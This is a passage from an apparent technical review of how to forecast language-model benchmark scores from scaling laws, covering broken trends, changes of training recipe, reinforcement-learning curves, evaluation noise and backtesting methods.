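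A gradual break gives some warning. If f is 1 and c₁ is 0.5, the error at 10^21 FLOP is already 76 percent instead of 80. Whether a forecaster would notice depends on how noisy the scores are.

Caballero and colleagues tested this limit by training tiny models to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included models trained on at least 720 examples, even though they averaged more than 1,000 runs at each training-set size. In a simulation without noise, they still needed points up to about 415. Repeating small runs can therefore reduce noise but cannot reveal a sharp break at a much larger scale.

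When the data do include a break, the formula often extrapolates well. It was the most accurate of five formulas on 75 percent of the language comparisons in a public collection of scaling data. But only half of those comparisons were benchmark tasks, and they covered just five BIG-Bench tasks, each tested with two prompts on a model of 262 million parameters. The formula's extra constants can also make forecasts worse. Its one-break version, the bending formula, did slightly worse on average than Apple's direct law.

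Even when a curve fits well, reporting the forecast as a single number gives false confidence. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most existing methods report only a single number. For a task whose trend may later break, a range of possible curves would better show the uncertainty.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average score can stay flat while scores on easy and hard questions change in ways a forecaster could use. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks and grouped the questions by difficulty. They measured how much of the probability a model gave to the listed options went to the right answer, with a share closer to 1 earning a higher score. As compute increased, scores on the hardest questions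 fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again.

Wu and Lo suggest that some abilities seem to emerge abruptly because opposite changes on easy and hard questions cancel out in the average score until both groups improve. Suppose the score on easy questions goes from 60 to 65 and back to 60, while the score on hard questions goes from 30 to 25 and back to 30. The average stays at 45 throughout. If both scores then rise by 10 points, the average suddenly starts to climb. On MMLU, Wu and Lo place the start of the climb at about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

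One of the hard MMLU questions asks which way heat *doesn't* flow under the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is from cold to hot without external energy. Models below the threshold gave this answer an average probability of 0.18 and gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the negation. NeQA tests for the same mistake.

However, the way Wu and Lo sort the questions could produce part of the pattern. They measure difficulty by the scores of the same weak models whose curves they plot. If those models tended to choose option A, questions with A as the right answer would look easy and the others hard. One of the "easiest" questions asks what share of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. The average probabilities fall steadily from 0.44 for A to 0.09 for D, which could reflect that tendency as much as knowledge of history.

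Wu and Lo also use the idea to forecast accuracy. They fit separate polynomial curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, average the two forecasts and convert the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the coming rise, while an ordinary S-shaped curve did not. But they located the threshold from the stronger models' results and chose the polynomials to match shapes they had already seen. A forecaster would not have that information. Plotting the groups separately is still an easy way to check whether their scores are changing when the average is flat.

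### How common irregular trends are

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed results from Gadre and colleagues, who had tested their models on 46 ordinary benchmark tasks. On 18 tasks, or 39 percent, the score followed a straight line once they had transformed the loss. The other 28 showed inverse scaling, changes of direction, heavy noise, no trend, or a sudden rise that an S-shaped curve fitted better.

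They also found that the choice of validation text, on which researchers measure the loss, can reverse a comparison between training sets. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the RedPajama collection did better at a given loss than models trained on C4 when the validation text was C4, but worse when it was computer code. Changing the validation text changed the losses but not the benchmark scores. This matters a great deal when comparing training recipes by loss, but much less to a developer who uses one recipe and one validation text throughout.

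Changing the test can also alter the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared these results with those of the *DataDecide* models on ten shared tasks. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the first set but followed a clean curve in the *DataDecide* set. The two studies used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the *DataDecide* models showed no trend, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range. The first set covered a wider range and did show a trend. The team left out another benchmark, Social IQa, because one version of the test software had the wrong answers in its key.

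The 39 percent figure is a poor estimate of the share of all benchmarks that can be forecast, because the models were small and many of the tasks were too hard or too noisy for them. Lourie and colleagues also counted S-shaped curves as irregular, although the two-step method routinely uses them. Averaging helps too, as the accurate forecast for 17 of these tasks showed. Apple forecast popular benchmarks accurately with its direct law, after correcting for chance and leaving out runs that scored near chance. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and say that better techniques may overcome the difficulties.

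These replies only partly solve the problem, because an average does not predict performance on a particular skill and Apple extrapolated only a short distance. The safest conclusion is that a forecaster has to establish a regular trend for each benchmark, using the same test setup as for the target run.

Averages can also hide failures that persist in larger models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. The smaller models averaged 66.1 percent on these problems and the larger ones 41.5 percent. Averaged over all 1,485 problems, that gap is less than 2 points, so a benchmark's overall score could easily keep rising with model size despite it. Some of the gap is probably luck, because selecting the problems where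 small models did best favours those where they got lucky.

*On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, counts inverse scaling whenever a larger model scores below a smaller one from the same family on a group of questions. This definition can catch declines that don't show up in an overall score, but if two models are equally good, the larger will score lower almost half the time by chance. A forecaster should therefore look for a decline that repeats across several sizes or on new questions.

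### When not to extrapolate

A score clearly below chance suggests that the model is consistently following a wrong rule, since a model that knows nothing should score near chance. The forecaster should check which wrong option the models choose and whether it would be correct for an easier version of the question. If so, the score may recover once models can handle the actual question, though nobody knows how to predict the scale at which that will happen.

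The wording of a task can also suggest, before there are any scores, that they may not improve steadily. Negations, redefined words, commands hidden in the text and instructions to break a familiar pattern all make the right answer conflict with a likely continuation. Examples in the prompt are also worth checking, because they may fit a simpler rule than the intended one.

The forecaster can then test the trend by fitting it to the smaller proxy runs and predicting the largest ones. Caballero and colleagues suggest a similar check for choosing the number of breaks. If the predictions are all too high or all too low, or if leaving out the smallest runs changes the slope, the curve is probably bending. A trend that passes this test could still break sharply at larger scales.

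The forecaster can also repeat the fit with another reasonable prompt and with easy and hard questions separated. If the direction changes, the forecaster should find out why before extrapolating the original curve. If scores appear to follow no trend, the forecaster should check the answer key and the range of losses covered, since a problem with either can hide normal improvement in the models.

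## When the large run uses a different recipe from the small ones

A trend that passes these checks still applies only to models trained with the same recipe as the proxy runs. Between the last proxy run and the target run, developers usually change the recipe, for example by using better data, a better architecture or a longer post-training stage. Few would give up an improvement to keep a forecast valid, so they end up with a forecast for a model they won't train.

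### From a better recipe to a wrong forecast

The forecaster can express a change of recipe as a gain in efficiency. If a new recipe reaches the same performance with half the compute, switching to it has the same effect as doubling the compute of the target run. Turning that into a score is easiest in logits, where the logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)). On an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of logits, s. A recipe that is g times as efficient therefore adds

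s × log₁₀(g).

If the slope s is 2 and the recipe is twice as efficient, the gain is 2 × log₁₀(2), or about 0.6 logits. This raises a forecast of 50 percent, which is a logit of 0, to 65 percent. The table applies the same slope to other cases.

| Efficiency of the new recipe | Change in logits | Result if the forecast was 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as efficient | −0.60 | 6% | 35% | 83% |
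| 1.1 times | +0.08 | 11% | 52% | 91% |
| 2 times | +0.60 | 17% | 65% | 94% |
| 4 times | +1.20 | 27% | 77% | 97% |

In the middle of the curve, a 10 percent gain moves the score by 2 points, and a doubling moves it by 15. The 2-point change is as large as the average error of Apple's direct law.

The conversion assumes that the new recipe helps equally on every task and at both small and large model sizes. Both assumptions often fail, so a forecaster needs to know what kind of change the developer made.

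### Different training data

Small runs are good at showing which of two data sets is better. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues ranked 25 text collections by the average accuracy of 150-million-parameter models trained on them. In about 80 percent of pairs, the higher-ranked collection also produced the better billion-parameter model. The smaller models used roughly a fiftieth of the compute.

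They also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to each collection, and none led to better decisions than ranking the collections at one size with the same compute. This is surprising, because a scaling law, unlike a ranking at one size, can predict that one collection will overtake another as models grow. The trends they observed did cross often, but it was hard to tell real crossings from noise. The compute needed for a useful ranking also varied greatly by task. On ARC-Easy, runs with about 1/100,000 of the target's compute were enough, while on BoolQ only the target runs themselves did better than guessing.

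A correct ranking does not say how far the score will move. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found a formula for this that works on losses. They paired models that had the same number of parameters N and tokens D but different training data, and related the two losses by

L₁ ≈ K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁.

L₀ is the loss of the model trained on the old data, L₁ is the loss of its partner trained on the new data, and E₀ and E₁ are the corresponding irreducible losses. If E₀ is 1.8, E₁ is 1.5, K is 1.2 and κ is 1.05, a scale that gives a loss of 2.3 on the old data gives 2.08 on the new data, and a scale that gives 2.0 on the old data gives 1.72 on the new data. Across six data sets, some all code and some with no code, κ stayed between 0.88 and 1.13, while K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72.

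The formula lets a developer reuse an old ladder after changing the training data. A scaling law translated using only eight runs on the new data explained at least 98.6 percent of the variance in the losses of 88 models, almost as much as a law fitted to all 88. A law fitted to the eight runs alone explained 45 to 97.5 percent, depending on the data set.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also measured how much ignoring a change of data increases prediction error. They predicted the loss on benchmark answers for 3.3-billion-parameter models, which used about 20 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. When they assumed that the new data would give the same loss as the old, the average error was 9.2 percent on HellaSwag and 24.8 percent on ARC-Easy. The best translation reduced these errors to 1.2 and 10.2 percent. But it needed a large model already trained on the old data, so it suits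 a developer's second large run better than its first. They did not predict accuracies, and they warn that the translation would no longer hold if the architecture or training algorithm changed.

Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, go all the way from the data mixture to the benchmark score. They treat the training text as a blend of hidden components and model the validation loss as

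L = C + Σ Kᵢ/(wᵢ^αᵢ M^βᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of component i in the mixture and M is the size of the model. An S-shaped curve then converts a weighted sum of losses on more than 200 validation sets into accuracy on each benchmark. They fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models with up to 150 million active parameters, and used it to choose a mixture for one with 1.2 billion.

In their results, changing the data alone raised the weighted average over seven benchmarks from 49.6 percent with a mixture designed by people to 51.4 percent with the mixture that had worked best for small models, and to 53.2 percent with the one chosen by the law. MMLU barely rose, from 57.3 to 57.7 percent, while HumanEval rose from 35.4 to 45.1 percent, so no single efficiency gain could describe both changes. HumanEval has only 164 problems, though, and some of its gain could be luck.

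The best mixture also shifted with model size, towards general knowledge and away from mathematics and code. A developer who uses the best mixture at each size will therefore deliberately change the recipe along the ladder. The main test was whether the law's mixture outperformed the others, which is weaker evidence of how closely the law predicts a score than a direct comparison of predicted and actual scores.

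A forecaster can detect the effect of a change in data by training one or two small models on the final mixture and comparing their scores on each benchmark with those of the matching proxy runs. Comparing only the general loss could miss a shift that affects one skill.

### Repeated data

Proxy runs are short enough that no text has to be repeated, but the target run may need more text than the developer has. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues assumes that every token is new. Each further pass over the same text helps less than the one before, and the paper finds that repetition can replace only a limited amount of new text. When the planned tokens exceed the unique ones, a forecaster who enters the total number of tokens as D will therefore predict too high a score.

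How many passes over the same data a model can benefit from depends on the rest of the recipe. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) trained models on a pool of a billion tokens. With a conventional batch size, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped improving after 8 passes. With a batch an eighth as large, it improved until the 20th pass. Further changes, such as repacking the documents into new sequences on every pass, extended this to the 32nd. Batch sizes set by two published rules for single-pass training would have been about three and five times larger than the best one.

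Giving the proxy runs the same number of passes over the data as the target run does not solve the problem. In Min's experiments, a model with 153 million parameters kept improving for 112 passes over the same pool, while the larger one improved for only 20. Small models can therefore keep improving at a level of repetition that would make the target run overfit. During training, overfitting shows up as a validation loss that stops falling while the training loss keeps falling.

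### Tokens per parameter and the final stage

Developers may also over-train the target model more heavily than the proxy models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that over-training is worthwhile when the compute budget includes sampling many answers from the model.

At a fixed training budget, training a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal lowers the score. Under the refitted formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with 29 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter reaches a loss of 2.03 with 10^23 FLOP. A model with 5.8 billion parameters and 500 tokens per parameter reaches 2.07 with the same budget, a loss the first design would reach with 41 percent of the compute. If the score rises by 2 logits for each tenfold increase in compute, a forecaster who extrapolated from compute alone and predicted 50 percent would see an actual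 score of 32 percent.

A formula with separate terms for N and D avoids most of this error, provided that the ladder varies both. *Skaling* (2026) adds an exponent that lets N and D interact, and reports extrapolation errors 1.5 to 3 times smaller than those of the usual formula. The fit also works when the ladder includes only small models trained on varying amounts of text and models of varying size trained on little text, which cuts the ladder's compute by up to a factor of ten.

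The last part of pretraining can raise the score further. Many developers combine the final lowering of the learning rate with a switch to a smaller, better selection of text, a stage known as annealing or mid-training. A ladder that leaves out this stage, as the OLMo 2 ladder did, forecasts the model's score before the stage begins. Li and colleagues were choosing data for this stage, so the 10-point difference on HumanEval suggests how much the stage can matter. The exact shape of the learning-rate schedule seems to matter much less, as long as every run completes its own schedule.

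### Gains that grow with scale

Architecture changes usually push the score above the forecast, since developers adopt the ones that help. But a test on small models may not show how much a change will help a large one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes two possibilities, using a plot of ability against the logarithm of compute. An improvement can raise the whole line, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor at every scale, or it can make the line steeper, in which case the factor grows with the size of the run.

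The best-measured case of a steeper line is the change from the LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, to the transformer, which nearly all of them now use. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The fitted curves imply a factor of about 77 at the compute developers were using in 2017, but this is a long extrapolation, because none of the models had more than 29 million parameters.

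Most other changes affected the slope less. It hardly changed when the team reversed four improvements made to the transformer since 2017, including its activation function and its normalization. But the gains from separate changes did not multiply. Separate tests implied that these improvements and the change from the LSTM would together cut the compute needed by a factor of 21.7, but the actual factor was 7.9. With a slope of 2 logits per tenfold increase in compute, a forecaster who multiplied the separate gains would predict a score of 71 percent for a model that scores 50 percent.

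*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design is worth a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. Based on the table above, a developer who measured 1.1 in its proxy runs would raise a forecast of 50 percent to 52 percent, but the large run would score 77 percent.

Davidson asks whether AI systems that improve algorithms could set off a rapid feedback loop without more hardware. The answer depends partly on how companies measure efficiency. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and that its 2025 recipe would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of about 3.3 times. The company could instead run the 2026 recipe at the scale of the 2025 model, 10^25 FLOP. If the old recipe would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model,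 the gain is only 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that companies use the first method, but argues that they probably measure progress every few months, which would keep the difference small. Davidson also asks companies to publish real numbers.

The first figure is the relevant one for a forecast because it applies at the scale of the target run. A developer can't measure it before training, but can compare the two recipes at several smaller sizes and see whether the gain grows with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a model with a single efficiency multiplier as misspecified because past progress has brought larger gains at larger scales.

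### Reinforcement learning

Post-training improves performance on some tasks much more than on others. Zhang and colleagues compared base models with the best post-trained models at the same pretraining compute. The base models were close to the best on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below them on difficult mathematics and instruction following. A forecast from a ladder of base models can therefore be reasonable for a finished model's knowledge but much too low for its mathematical ability.

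Forecasting the gain from reinforcement learning needs a curve of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. They fitted the curve to the early part of a run, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and then let the run continue.

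| Model | Fitted up to | Extrapolated to | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 2 times |
| Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model | 16,000 | 45,000 | 2.8 times |
| 8 billion parameters, with one part of the recipe changed at a time | 8,000 | 16,000 | 2 times |

The later results closely followed the curves. In three repeats of one run, the fitted ceiling varied by about 2 percentage points. These are good forecasts, but their distances are far smaller than the 300 of Delphi's loss forecast, and each forecast is for the rest of a run that has already begun. The validation problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

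The ceiling depended on the recipe. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress but improved the final results, so a short trial could favour the wrong recipe. Scout passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute, so a curve fitted on one base model does not carry over to another. Khatri and colleagues leave a law covering both pretraining and reinforcement learning to future work.

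Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such curves on other benchmarks in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, once on mathematics and once on mathematics and code. They fitted the curves to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. Afterwards the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and fell increasingly short of it. A forecaster could not have told from the first 200 steps which pattern to expect. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average score, but not for coding and planning.

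Reinforcement learning on one subject can raise or lower a model's scores on others. After training on the same mathematics problems, Qwen3's and Gemma 3's scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. The direction can also depend on the number of attempts allowed. In most cases that Cheng and colleagues examined, the trained model did better than its base model with one attempt but worse with 1,024. A forecaster who can run a short trial on a model from the ladder should measure each benchmark of interest, using the number of attempts the final test will allow.

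### Training on material like the test

A developer can also raise a model's benchmark score by training it on questions in the benchmark's style, or by accidentally including the benchmark itself in the training data. The score then exceeds the forecast without a matching gain in ability, and anyone who uses the score to judge how well the model does other work will overestimate it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a check that compares scores on two similar benchmarks of different ages. They used MATH-500, a set of competition problems that all the models could have been trained on, and the 2025 edition of AIME, which only models released after 6 February 2025 could have been trained on. If those later models had been trained on AIME 2025, they should score higher on it than their MATH-500 results imply. Among 90 models with comparable MATH-500 scores, the later ones did slightly better on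 AIME 2025 than expected, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The check would miss a developer who trained on competition mathematics in general, because that would raise both scores.

### How stable attainable scores have been

Public models show the combined effect of these changes over time. Zhang and colleagues fitted curves near the top of the range of their scores and estimated that a model pretrained with 10^24 FLOP could reach 83 percent on instruction following, 56 percent on MMLU-Pro and 54 percent on the hardest level of MATH.

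The four curves that held for later models include those for MMLU-Pro and for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their stability provides only limited reassurance, because each test extended only about three months ahead and covered only levels of compute at which both older and newer models existed. A flat line that did not vary with compute missed the intended coverage by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

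Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 percent on the hardest MATH problems and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Some of this reflects longer training, since the comparison holds size constant but not compute. When the team tested about 2,400 further models, released up to March 2026, the older curves still held for most tasks, but the mathematics curve was again too low. Mathematics scores had improved mostly at high compute and little in small models, as one would expect if recipe gains grow with scale.

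### Keeping a forecast valid

The cleanest remedy is to freeze the recipe before making the forecast and record it with the result. The recipe includes the data mixture, the number of passes over the data, the tokens per parameter, the final training stage and the post-training. If the developer later improves the recipe, it can keep the original forecast as a baseline and issue a second one for the new recipe.

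The second forecast requires rerunning part of the ladder. Eight small runs were enough to translate a loss curve between data sets, but a new architecture also needs at least one run near the top of the ladder, because its benefit may not show up in small runs. Li and colleagues compared five ways of spreading a fixed budget over model sizes, and got the lowest prediction error by concentrating the budget on the smallest and largest. If the new recipe's advantage is the same at both ends, the forecaster can reasonably apply it to the target run. If the advantage grows with model size, the measured value is better treated as a minimum.

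When there is no time to rerun anything, the forecaster has to widen the interval. Suppose the forecast is 50 percent, the slope is 2 logits per tenfold increase in compute, and the final recipe could be anywhere from 0.8 to 3 times as efficient as that of the proxy runs. The score could then be between 45 and 72 percent, before allowing for any error in the curve. The range extends further upwards because developers keep the changes that help and drop the ones that don't. A developer preparing safeguards should plan for the upper end.

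## Measuring noise and testing a method on past models

Even with a fixed training recipe, a model's score depends partly on chance. Forecasters need to know how much, because otherwise they can't tell whether a forecast's accuracy reflects the method or luck.

### A limited number of questions

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions that could test the same skill, and another equally good sample would give a somewhat different score. For n independent questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score p as

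√(p(1 − p)/n).

The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times the standard error. GPT-4's score of 67 percent on HumanEval's 164 problems has a standard error of 3.7 points and a margin of about 7 points. A score of 80 percent on 500 questions has a margin of about 3.5 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many questions.

Forecasts of 62 and 72 percent would both fall within the margin around GPT-4's score, so that score could not show which forecaster had better predicted the model's coding ability. The margin matters less to someone who wants only the HumanEval score, because the noise from choosing questions disappears when the set of questions is fixed, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Repeated tests could therefore show that a method predicts HumanEval scores to within 2 points, but not that it predicts coding ability that precisely.

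*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula usually makes error bars much too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model solves none of 30 problems, for example, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, although a model with a true success rate of 9 percent would fail all 30 about 6 percent of the time.

Margins are also too narrow when questions are related. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. If each group has m questions and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group, the variance grows by a factor of

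1 + (m − 1)ρ.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much noise increases when test problems share templates, using GSM-Symbolic, which creates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants from each of ten templates. The usual 95 percent confidence interval was about as wide with ten templates as with 100, so it contained the model's score on the full pool only 51 percent of the time. Grouping matters much less on SWE-bench Verified, where the code repository a task comes from explains only about 3 percent of the variation in results.

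### Answers, training runs and prompts

A model that samples its answers can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so two-thirds of the variance in the score comes from sampling the answers and one-third from the choice of questions. Averaging four answers per question halves the total variance, and averaging more can remove at most two-thirds of it.

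This noise is severe on short tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, the largest on competition tests of 30 and 40 questions. The higher figures may be ranges, since a score based on 30 independent answers can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points.

Training also adds noise. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random seed for their initial parameters. They write that scores generally vary between seeds by much less than the 95 percent margin due to the limited number of questions, but they measure the variation between seeds as a single standard deviation. The table gives both as 95 percent margins, averaged over the course of training.

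| Benchmark | Questions | Final score | Margin from questions | Margin from seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 42.7% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, ranked | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| MMLU, lettered | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7% | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9% | 4.0 | 2.2 |

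On large benchmarks, the seed can matter as much as the choice of questions. Loss varies far less between training runs. When Min trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separately drawn sets of text, the standard deviation of the validation loss was at most 0.003 nats, or about 0.1 percent.

When sources of noise are independent, the squares of their margins add, so margins of 4.0 and 2.2 points give a total margin of 4.6 points. Reducing the largest source first is therefore best.

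The prompt format and wrong labels cause errors that averaging can't remove. In Madaan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B scored 18 points higher on the lettered version of MMLU than on the ranked version. If 5 percent of the answers in a key were wrong, a perfect model would score only 95 percent.

### Signal and noise

A noisy benchmark can still be useful if the differences between models are large enough. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues define signal as the gap between the best and worst scores among models trained with similar compute, divided by their average score. Noise is the standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints of one run, divided by the average of those scores. If models score from 40 to 50 percent with an average of 45, the signal is about 0.22. If the last checkpoints of a run average 45 percent with a standard deviation of 0.9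 points, the noise is 0.02 and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 11.

Measuring how much scores vary between checkpoints can substitute for repeating training runs, and it takes less compute. The team trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different seeds and ten with the data in different orders. Benchmarks that varied more between checkpoints also varied more between these runs, with R² values of 0.82 for seeds and 0.86 for data order.

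The main analysis covered 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code, and 465 models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters, including 120 checkpoints from just four runs. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models' results correctly predicted which of two training sets would be better for a billion-parameter model. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well.

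The noise in the target run was the relevant quantity for forecasting a score. The team used the OLMo 2 ladder to predict the 13-billion-parameter model's results. Across benchmarks, the prediction error had a correlation of 0.65 with the noise over that model's last 30 checkpoints, so noise accounts for about 43 percent of the variation in error. An error smaller than the checkpoint noise is partly luck, because another checkpoint would have given a different error.

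Replacing the usual score with bits per byte on the correct answer was the most effective remedy, and it reduced the relative error on 73 percent of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Error with the usual score | Error with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| MBPP | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| MATH | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| HumanEval | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 1.0% |
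| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 7.6% | 27.8% |
| Average score on all 30 | 2.3% | 0.4% |

The two columns list errors in different quantities, and a forecaster who needs a pass rate still has to convert bits per byte into a pass rate.

Averaging the last checkpoints of each proxy run helped less. With bits per byte as the score, it reduced the error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. The error for the 30-benchmark average fell from 1.03 to 0.86 percent. The error for GSM8K fell from 7.5 to 3.9 percent, but the error for HumanEval rose from 7.7 to 8.9 percent.

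The team also tried dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios improved the choice between training sets by 2.6 percentage points and made the target's score less noisy. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may reveal bad questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with many wrong labels were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This evidence is weak, since about seven of MMLU's 57 subjects would be on both lists by chance.

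### How to run a backtest

A backtest fits a forecasting method to older or weaker models and checks its predictions for newer or stronger ones. The models can be split by compute, to test whether the fitted curve extends to larger training runs, or by release date, to test whether it still holds when training recipes change. A split by release date doesn't test extrapolation to more compute if the older and newer models cover the same compute range, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

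The forecaster then uses only the earlier part to fit the method and to carry out every preparatory step that depends on data, such as calculating principal components, estimating chance level, sorting questions by difficulty and deciding which runs are too noisy. If the strongest models influence any of these steps, the forecast uses information about the results it is supposed to predict.

Choosing between formulas requires a third group of models for validation. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, validated them on models with 67 to 134 million, and kept those with 268 million for the final test. Forcing the two exponents in the formula to be equal slightly improved the final test result but made the validation results worse, so a forecaster would have adopted the change only by using the final test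 to choose the formula.

A forecast's error means little without a naive baseline to compare it with, such as assuming the target will score the same as the best earlier model. Zhang and colleagues compared their S-shaped curve for the top of the range of scores with a single constant and with a step function with one constant for each range of compute. On later models, the S-shaped curve's loss was 21 percent lower than the constant's but only about 1 percent lower than the step function's, so most of the improvement came from knowing the compute rather than from the exact shape of the curve.

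Their measure, pinball loss, also works well for scoring intervals. For a curve meant to lie above 98 percent of models, a model 10 points above it adds 9.8 to the loss and a model 10 points below it adds 0.2. Scoring both ends of an interval this way penalizes intervals that miss too many results and intervals that are needlessly wide. Counting the results that fall inside the intervals is not enough, because an interval from 0 to 100 percent always contains the result. When Cai and colleagues tested their 95 percent intervals, nearly all contained the observed scores, but the intervals for GPQA and MuSR (a test of multi-step reasoning) were much wider than the rest.

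Finally, the forecaster should repeat the test with lower and lower compute limits for the fit and report the error at each extrapolation distance. A single error figure is misleading, as Lourie and colleagues show by fitting the same loss formula to several independent samples of small runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because each sample gave a very different estimate of the irreducible loss.

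### How a backtest can flatter a method

Leakage, meaning that information from the test models or questions gets into the fit, is easy to miss. Qiu first divided GSM-Symbolic's templates into two parts separately within each difficulty level. Because the levels contain versions of the same original questions, 28 to 37 of the roughly 35 questions in the first part also appeared in the second. Dividing by original question instead barely changed the main result but lowered the estimated correlation for 16 attempts from 0.42 to 0.28. Related models cause the same problem, so when Cai and colleagues predicted the post-trained version of Llama 3 70B, they excluded its base model and everything derived from that base model from the fit.

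A forecaster can also choose the formula after seeing the result. Bhagia and colleagues tried three kinds of loss for their ladder. Their default gave an average relative error of 5.9 percent over eight benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model. Picking the best loss for each benchmark afterwards would cut this to about 2 percent, but the gain might not carry over to the next model. On OpenBookQA, loss on web text gave the lowest error of the three for the 7-billion-parameter model (2.0 percent) but the highest for the 13-billion-parameter model (10.4 percent).

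Leaving out unpredictable tasks can have the same effect. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, only 39 percent of tasks followed a regular trend, and a backtest limited to those tasks would make the method look far more reliable than it is. Bhagia and colleagues left out BoolQ and Winogrande, but this made little difference. Their average error was 5.9 percent, and including the two tasks would have made it 5.8 percent. Excluding tasks is legitimate if the forecaster can apply the rule before the target run, but the reported error then holds only for tasks that pass the rule.

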